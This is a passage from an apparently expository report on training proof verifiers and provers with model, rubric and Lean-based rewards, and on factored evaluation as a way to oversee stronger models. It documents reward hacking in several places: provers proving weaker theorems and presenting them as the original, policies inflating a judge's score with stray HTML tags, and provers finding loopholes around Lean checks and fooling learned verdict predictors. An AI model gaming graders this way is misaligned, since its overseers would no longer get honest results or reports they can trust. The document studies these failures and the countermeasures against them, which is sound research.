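Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults described in the verifier's analysis exist and justify its score. They trained it on analyses that experts had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an invented fault could earn nothing.

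The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier also supplied part of the reward, so some of the improvement could reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The two models can label new proofs together. The verifier analyses a proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times and takes a majority vote. If the meta-verifier confirms enough analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments.

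### Other ways to get training labels

To get training data with many kinds of mistakes, Yang, Wang and colleagues (*ProofVerifier*, 2026) had several models write proofs from scratch, rephrase reference solutions, and fill in key steps that the researchers had removed. The last method produced subtle gaps that resemble human errors.

Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs with unanimous verdicts. They also grouped the proofs by problem source, writing method and model, had people check a sample from each group, and discarded any group that failed. Of the 30 groups they checked, 18 passed, with average agreement of 94.3% between models and people. The final set has 20,904 examples and took under 100 hours of human checking, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label every proof. But if all three models miss an error, the proof enters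 the data as correct unless it is in the checked sample.

The verifier writes an analysis and then a verdict, and its reward depends only on the verdict. Since a guess is right about half the time, training can reinforce a bad analysis that happens to precede a correct verdict. Ordinary GRPO weighting favored short answers that accepted the proof without examining it, while giving every token equal weight produced long, repetitive answers. Yang and colleagues used a mixture of the two weightings. They also had another model withhold the reward from garbled analyses, which made up 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs in one sample.

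On 238 proofs with human labels, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter verifier and from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The table shows how often the smaller verifier rejected flawed proofs.

| Main fault | Share of flawed proofs | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
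| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

These figures imply the trained verifier accepted about 90% of the valid proofs and 43% of the flawed ones. If used as a reward, it would often give credit to a proof that skips the hard part.

*LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes each step in English and in Lean without seeing whether the Lean version works. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The English steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. A second model tries to remove cases where only the Lean code was wrong. This produces 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, without human annotation. The verifier trained on these labels reads only the English steps.

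Under this convention, steps 5 and 6 of the primes proof are incorrect. A verifier that approves everything would get four of the six labels right, so rewarding average accuracy would encourage it to miss the gap. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead multiply the share of correct steps that the verifier recognizes by the share of incorrect steps that it recognizes:

reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps found × share of incorrect steps found) + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0)

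Approving everything now earns 0. Flagging only step 5 earns 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3, or 0.65. (If the proof has no error, the part in brackets is 1 only when the verifier approves every step.)

The table compares verifiers trained from the same model with the same number of updates. The first column gives the share of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain competition proofs with human labels. Their scores are the average of the accuracy on valid proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones, so random guessing gets 50%. ProcessBench mostly tests whether a verifier can find the first error in short solutions.

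| Verifier | LeanPRM's own test | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |

LeanPRM's labels beat PRM800K's human labels on the proof tests, but not on ProcessBench. ProcessBench counts a missing reason as an error only when it makes the solution invalid, whereas LeanPRM always counts it. The researchers think this explains most of the difference. They didn't train on the same proofs with labels from an ordinary judge, so the gains may come from practice on proofs as much as from Lean.

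The negative labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound. The researchers think most of these were correct steps whose Lean versions had failed. When the verifier chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, only slightly more often than random choice (32.4%).

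### Agreement with human graders

The best models still fall short of experts on some tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to make 48 proofs of six olympiad problems. They measured agreement with a kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

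Several models graded too generously. Gemini 3 Pro overrated the proofs by about 1.4 points on average, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. Its kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when the researchers had it argue for each possible grade and then judge which argument was fairest. Planted errors may differ from those a policy makes, so *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses only errors that arose naturally in proofs by frontier models.

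Ma and colleagues examined proofs that their grader and experts scored differently. The grader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps. When it was too harsh, it had often deducted points twice for the same flaw or required a reason for every small step.

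Even recent models can miss omissions in a proof. One proof in *LeanPRM*'s test establishes an inequality, defines a symbol and then stops before reaching the theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) accepted every step. In the main runs, all four mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs, though some of these depend on Lean's strict conventions.

High accuracy may also come from superficial clues. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains a line of three hyphens and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was right on 65% of one widely used test, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models tended to fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used hyphens to separate sections.

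They also had GPT-5 grade 48 flawed proofs of two hard problems, and it accepted seven. If a grader accepts flawed proofs at that rate and never rejects a valid one, and only one proof in 20 is valid, about three-quarters of the proofs it accepts will be flawed. This is a serious obstacle to training on hard problems, where valid proofs are rare.

Human grades contain errors too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 proofs that people had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine contained a critical error, nine contained a minor one, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Published accuracy figures may therefore understate the accuracy of strong graders. Even so, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced an automatic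 grader for olympiad proofs, relies on human experts for its main results.

### Whole proofs or separate steps

Checking every step separately can make a grader too strict, because small error rates compound, as they do under all-or-nothing claim rewards. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, a valid 50-step proof has only a 36% chance of passing. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this by having a model judge highlighted steps and accepting a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often valid, but the grader rejected so many valid ones that its overall accuracy fell, and judging the whole proof at once worked better.

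Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, found a similar trade-off on 21 research-level proofs. The step-by-step system had to expand each step and name everything it relied on. It rejected all ten flawed proofs, while a check of the whole proof caught eight. The two that the whole-proof check missed presented false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. But the step-by-step system failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. In one case, it did not assume that a certain kind of group is linear, which specialists take for granted.

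Huang and colleagues check the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. Repeating the whole-proof check and taking a majority vote barely helped, because a flawed proof still passes if most checks miss the error.

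How the proof is divided also matters. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. A checker judges each module, assuming the results it uses are correct, and another model decides which reported errors are serious. On competition proofs, this method and a whole-proof judge both found about 90% of the wrong steps over repeated runs, but checking by module raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with known errors, where the proofs were longer, it found significantly more of the errors than the whole-proof judge.

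## Training provers on proof graders

A proof grader can supply the reward for training a *prover*, a policy that writes proofs. The prover writes several proofs of the same theorem, the grader scores each one, and GRPO makes the above-average proofs more likely.

Suppose a proof of the earlier theorem about primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 earns only 4 marks out of 7 because it gives no reason for its fifth step. Early in training, the four proofs in a group might score 4, 1, 1 and 0. The flawed proof is the best, so GRPO reinforces every word of it, including the unexplained step. Later, a group might score 7, 7, 4 and 4, and the same proof falls below the average of 5.5. The prover can therefore learn to give the missing reason only once some of its attempts include that reason and the grader gives them more marks.

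### A prover that grades its own proofs

Shao and colleagues trained the DeepSeekMath-V2 prover on 17,503 contest problems, using scores from their verifier. When they asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. This is a practical problem because hard theorems often take several drafts, and a model has to find the mistakes in one draft to correct them in the next.

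They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the prover lists the faults it sees and gives itself 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × agreement × quality

The proof score comes from the verifier. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between the prover's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. Quality measures whether the faults listed in the prover's self-assessment exist and justify the score it gave. Output in the wrong format gets zero reward.

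| Verifier's score | Prover's score for itself | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that rates its own proof as worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect earns nothing. But if the verifier misses a fatal error and the prover reports it, as in the second row, the prover loses 0.24. The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

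Improving the verifier reduces this problem, so Shao and colleagues alternated between training the verifier and the prover. In each round, they trained the verifier first, then started the prover from the verifier's weights and trained it to write proofs. Some of the new proofs contained errors that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. Once labelled, these proofs became training data for the next verifier.

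In results from late 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal level. The model also scored 118 points on the Putnam, above the top human score of 90. Experts checked the proofs.

These results required far more computation than writing one proof. The search started with 64 proofs, could produce 512 revised proofs in each later round, and could run for 16 rounds. In a test on 91 easier problems without revision, the model did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject. However, the final version of the project's own verifier graded the proofs in that test, so the comparison may favor a prover trained to satisfy it.

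### QED-Nano and the choice of grader

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues described QED-Nano, a prover with only 4 billion parameters. Its grader scores each proof out of 7, using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote in advance for that problem.

To choose a grader, they measured how much each candidate's mistakes would affect GRPO. The example below uses invented grades to show why this measure can differ from ordinary accuracy.

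| Proof | Reference grade | Lenient grader | Erratic grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Both graders are wrong by one point on average. But GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score, which removes the lenient grader's error. The erratic grader's scores still rank B above C, so training on them would reinforce the wrong proof. Qu and colleagues therefore subtracted each problem's average grade before comparing a grader with the reference.

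On 438 human-graded solutions, this error was 1.56 points with a simple prompt and 1.21 with a prompt requiring strict use of the marking scheme. In a second test, on proofs more like those in training, the small grader chosen for training had an error of 1.19 points, compared with 1.16 for the grader six times its size. Also giving the small grader a reference proof raised its error slightly. An error of more than a point is still substantial on a 7-point scale. The method also accounts only for leniency that applies equally to every proof of a problem. A grader that is generous mainly to the worst proofs, as o3 was without a marking scheme, would still distort the reward.

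QED-Nano first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained with reinforcement learning, making 16 attempts at each problem. In some of this training, the prover worked through long attempts in stages, and another model summarized the work so far between stages. The table separates the effects of imitation, reinforcement learning and a search at test time.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
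|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-4B | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With a search at test time | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 (685 billion parameters) | 57.9% | 60.6% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.7% | 66.7% | 83.2% |

Reinforcement learning added nearly 12 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation had already doubled the score. Gemini 3 Pro graded both proof tests and had written the marking schemes for training, so some of the ProofBench gain could come from proofs written in a style that suits its grading. This concern applies less to the 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench, because those problems have known answers and the training didn't reward final answers alone.

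The reinforcement learning took four days and 9,216 hours of H100 processor time, according to a copy of the model's documentation hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs AI models for customers. One attempt at a problem used about 94,000 tokens on average, while the search used about 2 million, 22 times as many. Qu and colleagues put the cost of running the small model, even with the search, at no more than a third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

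The overlong proofs came mainly from imitating example proofs rather than from training on a grader. The examples had at most 45,000 tokens, but the model trained on them often wrote hundreds of thousands, especially when its attempt was failing. Reinforcement learning made the outputs shorter. Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment*, a reusable version of the training setup, includes an optional length penalty.

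### Rewarding individual steps

A score for the whole proof reinforces bad steps in good proofs and discourages good steps in bad ones. To measure how often this might happen, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model judge the steps in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. The problems asked for final answers, not proofs. The model judged 18% of the steps to be wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 50% to be right in solutions with a wrong answer.

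The SRaR method uses criteria that GPT-5 wrote after comparing correct and flawed solutions to the same problem. Some criteria describe sound steps, some describe likely mistakes, and some give a bonus for extras such as checking the result another way. The judge decides whether each criterion applies and, if so, to which step. If a criterion about a likely arithmetic mistake applies to step 3, the penalty falls only on the text of step 3.

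SRaR then compares the rubric scores for each step across the group's solutions and adds the results to the usual advantage for a correct final answer. The comparison is not always fair, because two solutions may do quite different things in the same-numbered step.

Across six mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5%. Training with a rubric reward that gave one score to the whole solution produced an average of 69.0%, and rewarding only the final answer produced 67.3%. When training did not compare each step across solutions, the model learned to put everything into a single step, and its average fell to 56.8%.

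Training with the single rubric score also made the model correct itself repeatedly. On AIME 2025, the average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with the single score and 14.8 with SRaR. The share of solutions that got stuck in loops was 48.1% with the single score and 26.5% with SRaR. Rubric training didn't introduce looping in general, since the untrained model's share was 56.8%. That share is high because the definition of looping also covers repeated headings and paragraphs.

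There is less evidence that SRaR makes the reasoning itself sounder. In one attempt at each of 30 problems, the SRaR model wrote 14 solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps, while the model trained on the single score wrote 10.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A rubric can also target steps that reach the right answer without justification. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that the main purpose of rubrics for intermediate steps is to detect such reasoning. An extreme example is "simplifying" 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which happens to give the correct answer, 1/4.

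Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied miracle steps, where a solution goes wrong and then suddenly states the correct result. They suspected that the model had memorized some of these answers. When they made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 top candidates for 83% of the problems where it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where it had reached a right answer through other kinds of bad reasoning. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

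Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as a justified link between steps or a proof that covers more than a few examples. A 4-billion-parameter grader learned to imitate Gemini's rubric scores, and the grader's scores became the reward for a policy of the same size. This policy produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for a policy rewarded for final answers. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

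The solutions also became longer, and errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to more detailed working, which leaves more room for small mistakes. Gemini judged which solutions were sound, although people who checked its judgments found no bias toward the rubric-trained policy.

### How provers get past graders

Graders sometimes treat a serious gap as a minor one, so a prover could learn to write "clearly" instead of proving the hard step, or to cite an unproved lemma. There is little direct evidence that training has produced either behavior, and the clearest documented cases of provers exploiting graders involve other methods.

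One way a prover can mislead a grader is to prove an easier theorem. *QED* (2026), a project separate from QED-Nano, uses several models together to work on open problems. It reports that models sometimes weakened the conclusion, added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. For example, a prover asked to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 might correctly prove only that there are infinitely many odd primes. A grader that checked only the steps would miss the problem, because every step would be valid. The researchers saw this while generating proofs, not during training, but a reward that accepted such proofs would encourage more of them.

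*QED* also found that a single checker often missed critical problems when it had to examine the theorem statement, citations, logic and every step. This is a good reason to compare the statement with the original in a separate check.

Much cruder tricks can fool weak graders. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to reward answers to school mathematics problems. The policy learned to add stray brackets and HTML tags, which raised the judge's score sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. A KL penalty prevented most of this hacking. Penalizing large gradients, which become more common when hacking begins, also prevented most of it and gave better final accuracy than the KL penalty.

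QED-Nano's researchers trained it without a KL penalty and found no clear signs of hacking. An experienced evaluator from the team read a sample of its proofs and agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most problems. The one large disagreement was over a solution full of calculations that Gemini graded too generously. This is reassuring, but one person's review of a sample can't rule out less common kinds of hacking. The review also checked Gemini's grades, not those of the smaller grader that supplied the reward.

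A stricter countermeasure is to check each proof several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all accept it. If each check independently misses a flaw 60% of the time, all eight miss it less than 2% of the time. But if each check also rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, only 66% of valid proofs pass. Checks by the same model often miss the same flaws, so repetition helps less than this calculation suggests. The paper also trains its verifier on a meta-verifier's grades, and the full system clearly beat GPT-5.5 at judging proofs. This is not yet evidence that training with the verifier produces a better prover.

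A stronger grader should also help, although Mahmoud and colleagues found that it reduced the hacking of ordinary rubrics without ending it.

### Rewards from Lean

The proof-checking program Lean avoids many of these problems. A formal proof in Lean is code, so confident wording doesn't affect whether the program accepts it. Lean can also give feedback on individual parts of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this feedback, rather than a model's judgment, to reward each *tactic*, a command that carries out one move in the proof. It counts everything after the first error as wrong.

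A prover can still exploit the checks around Lean. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the share of successful attempts surged around step 80 because the prover had found loopholes that let fake proofs pass. The developers wrote a program to detect cheating by analyzing the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80. This largely suppressed the fake proofs and raised the share of valid ones.

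The surrounding checks have to confirm, for instance, that the prover did not change the theorem, and reject proofs containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. These tasks are narrower than judging whether an argument in English is convincing, so developers can fix loopholes more definitively.

Lean checks also take time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026), 64 copies of Lean running in parallel took about seven minutes to check 1,024 proofs, which was 40% of the time for each training step. About 3.6% of the proofs exceeded the one-minute limit and received no reward. When the researchers allowed ten minutes, more than half of these turned out to be valid.

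They therefore trained models to predict Lean's verdicts. They waited about 90 seconds for Lean, which finished checking about 43% of the proofs in that time, and used predictions for the rest. This shortened each training step by nearly a third. The share of miniF2F test problems that the prover solved on its first attempt rose from 53.8% before this training to 62.2%, almost the same as the 62.4% it reached with Lean alone.

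However, the prover gradually found proofs that the predictors wrongly accepted. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each predictor accepted by step 250, in separate training runs.

| Predictor | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|
| Two models that must both accept the proof | 28.9% |
| One model that answers "true" or "false" | 74.1% |
| A small classifier | 99.6% |

The best predictor had accepted 17.8% at step 25. The small classifier ended up accepting almost everything, even though Lean still supplied some of the rewards. This is the clearest measurement of how a learned proof checker degrades when a prover trains against it, because Lean can check whether each formal proof is valid, and no equally reliable check exists for proofs in ordinary language.

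The main drawback of using Lean is that a person or model has to translate the theorem and its proof from English into code. If the translated theorem differs in meaning from the original, a valid formal proof doesn't establish the original claim. A sound argument can also fail because of how it is written in code. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' data, about a third of failed attempts appeared to fail for such reasons. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 120 of the failing steps from these attempts and judged 103 to be sound. A reward based directly on whether Lean accepts a proof would have penalized the prover for those steps too.

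### The strongest provers in late 2026

Translating written proofs into Lean has become much less of an obstacle for the strongest systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a major open problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). That month, OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, readers still depend on people or models to judge the written proof.

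Others can use the proof code to check a result, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewards it used to train the model. They could include known final answers, Lean verdicts, rubric grades for written proofs, or some combination. The model's success in mathematics is therefore not evidence that any one of these rewards produced it. It is also unclear how much of the model's ability came from training and how much from computation spent on each problem.

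In April, Qu and colleagues described the training of the leading proprietary provers as largely undisclosed. The best public information comes from projects such as DeepSeekMath-V2, whose reward formula is known, and QED-Nano, which released its data and code as well. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) later described the training of NVIDIA's Nemotron for olympiad problems.

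## How closely this matches factored evaluation

*Factored evaluation* is a proposal for judging work that no single judge could assess as a whole. People or weak models each answer a small question about the work, and their answers are combined into a verdict. The hope is to use these verdicts to train a fast model to do work that none of the judges could do or check alone. The research organisation Ought developed the idea in 2019, four years before FActScore, as a way to supervise experts who know more than their supervisor. Claim rewards use much of the same method, but mostly on an easier problem.

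### The original proposal

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand out tasks to 100 fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 helpers, and you can keep adding levels. Each helper sees only a small piece of the problem. Ought wanted to know which problems such a team could and couldn't solve.

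Ought first had people split up tasks. In March 2019, it switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku, and that splitting up any interesting task took a huge number of steps. The switch also let developers keep using models trained end to end, as long as someone could evaluate the output.

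Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from the same year, uses the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of possible complications, and another recommends it because it pays for itself within ten years. The patient can't tell which answer is better, but can check a simpler one, such as a list of the factors that the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. Simpler answers like this help the patient judge which factors matter, and then how surgery and glasses compare on each. If the experts are models, the patient's final choice serves as their reward.

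*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had already described how to train a single model on a team's answers. In its method, *iterated amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model learns to give the team's answers by itself. The improved model then replaces the old copies, so the team can answer harder questions.

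One of Christiano and colleagues' test problems is to find where a card ends up after 16 repeats of the same shuffle. The team asks where the card is after eight shuffles, then where a card in that position goes after eight more. The trained model gives the final position directly, and may use a very different method from the team's. A short program split the problems in these experiments, so they don't show that people can split real problems this way. The researchers also trained the model to imitate the team, but expected many applications to train it with a reward based on the team's judgment. Ought describes factored evaluation as amplification with reinforcement learning.

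*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which models trained on easier tasks help a person evaluate a model on a harder one. To judge a fantasy novel, for example, the person might use helpers that summarize the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. The person trains each helper in the same way, on a task narrower than writing a novel.

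These ideas still appear in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which describes having people check easier subtasks and using their judgments to evaluate the main task.

### What a claim reward keeps and what it leaves out

| Factored evaluation | Claim reward |
|---|---|
| A judgment is too hard to make all at once | Is this long biography accurate? |
| A judge chooses subquestions | A claim extractor lists all the claims |
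| Helpers answer them, asking further questions if necessary | A verifier compares each claim with search results |
| A judge decides what the answers add up to | A formula such as *F*/(*T* + 1) combines the verdicts |
| The judgment trains a model | GRPO trains the policy |

The claim reward has only one level of questions. If the verifier can't settle a claim, it marks the claim undetermined instead of asking a simpler question that might help. Iterated amplification also splits each question only once per round, but it gains depth over rounds because its helpers learn to answer questions that once needed splitting. A claim reward's verifier usually stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't become able to judge harder claims as the policy improves. DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to the original idea, since its verifier learns from the prover's new proofs.

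The claim extractor also splits every answer in the same way, whereas a judge in Ought's scheme could focus on the doubtful part, perhaps by asking whether the savings from eye surgery allow for a second operation. In some decomposed rewards, the questions do depend on the answers. RLAC's critic picks the claims most likely to be false, and DR Tulu writes new criteria after comparing the policy's reports.

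Most of the lowest-level questions are lookups, such as whether a web page gives the same date as the answer. Christiano and colleagues had harder judgments in mind, such as comparing two designs for a transit system. Helpers estimate costs, delays and the effects on different groups of passengers, but someone then has to decide how much delay is acceptable for a given saving, which no search can settle. A claim reward fixes such trade-offs in advance by giving every claim the same weight.

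Ought's participants tried something like a claim reward. In one strategy, Claim Validation, they split each expert's answer into claims and asked the experts for evidence on each claim and arguments about how good that evidence was. Ought thought the strategy was promising but insufficient by itself.

### True claims that mislead together

Suppose an answer about eye surgery accurately describes the short recovery time, the money saved on glasses and the many satisfied patients, but never mentions complications. A claim checker would give it full marks. A rubric would catch the omission only if one of its criteria covered complications.

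The order of true statements can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story where Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Describing the same events with the outing first suggests that it provoked the violence.

To build more cases like this, they took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary and wrote new versions with the events in a different order, from heavily shuffled to barely changed. People who checked 200 of the new versions found the events intact in at least 98% of them. Zheng and colleagues then measured how likely each method was to score a true summary above a reordered one, where 50% is chance. All three methods in the table used GPT-4o mini.

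| Method | Average | Smallest changes in order |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, one claim at a time | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| One judgment of the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, claims plus their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Checking the claims separately was no better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore, which also checks how many pairs of events are in the right order. Moving Amy's outing to the front reverses two of the three pairs, so the order score is 1/3. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of events that are true, so the misleading story gets 1/3 instead of 1. But on average DoveScore was only a point better than having the same model read the whole text, and for the smallest changes it was slightly worse. An order check also can't detect an omission.

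Models produce misleading combinations without being asked to. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave models Wikipedia passages about people who share a name. One resulting biography of Dick Hanley gave his birth year as 1936, which is a swimmer's, and his death year as 1970, which is that of a man known for American football. The biography had a FActScore of 100% even though it described someone who never existed. Chiang and Lee propose grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checking the whole group against a single person's article. When human annotators did this, two open models scored 8% to 16% lower than their FActScores.

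Leike and colleagues anticipated the general problem, warning that the split has to be exhaustive because the model may change an aspect in an undesirable way if nobody evaluates it. The filler claims in Amatya and colleagues' training runs showed that relevance is one such aspect. Leike and colleagues suggested having another model criticise the split for what it leaves out, which is roughly what RubricArmor does with rubrics.

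A more direct remedy is to ask someone whether the parts of an argument together support its conclusion, as Ought (2020) did in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. The argument failed if any step looked weak.

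| What the judges saw | Accuracy on 49 claims |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the cut-offs for a "weak" step after seeing the data. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 59% or 55%. Ought also couldn't tell whether the extra level of subclaims made a real difference.

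With one set of cut-offs, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. It is therefore necessary to ask judges whether the subclaims together establish the claim, though they may still miss a gap.

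### How much the successes prove

The best argument for counting claim rewards as progress on factored evaluation is that they work at a scale Ought never reached. Ought collected 2,722 judgments for its film-review experiment. In an earlier experiment, judges could read only 650 characters of a music review and had to question one honest and one dishonest expert. Twenty-two people worked on a single case for more than two months without finishing it. Chen and colleagues at Meta checked about 16,000 answers in training. If these had around 40 claims each, like the answers in their tests, the verifier gave more than 600,000 verdicts.

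Their trained model also writes a fluent answer in one pass, as Ought and Christiano and colleagues wanted, even though the evaluation is split into parts.

The main objection is that the checker in these experiments is rarely weaker than the policy.

| Experiment | Policy | Checker | Extra help for the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Meta) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | Google results |
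| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 4 or 8 billion | 32 billion | Saved web pages |
| QED-Nano | 4 billion | 20 billion | Marking schemes by Gemini 3 Pro |

The extra help would give even a weaker checker a large advantage. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their web pages by searching Google with a reference answer to each prompt, so the pages were likely to cover what a good answer should say. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives its judge a source passage that it hides from the policy. KLCF doesn't use searches during training, but Li and colleagues trained their truthfulness model with Wikipedia because they recognized that relying on the starting model's own knowledge could reinforce its mistakes.

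A supervisor can legitimately rely on having more information than the model it supervises. A weak verifier with a good search engine could catch a much stronger model giving the wrong date for a treaty. But a stronger model would be most valuable for reaching conclusions that nobody has published yet, and a search couldn't settle those. Good results on biographies are therefore weak evidence that the method could supervise original research.

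### Weaker judges and deeper splits

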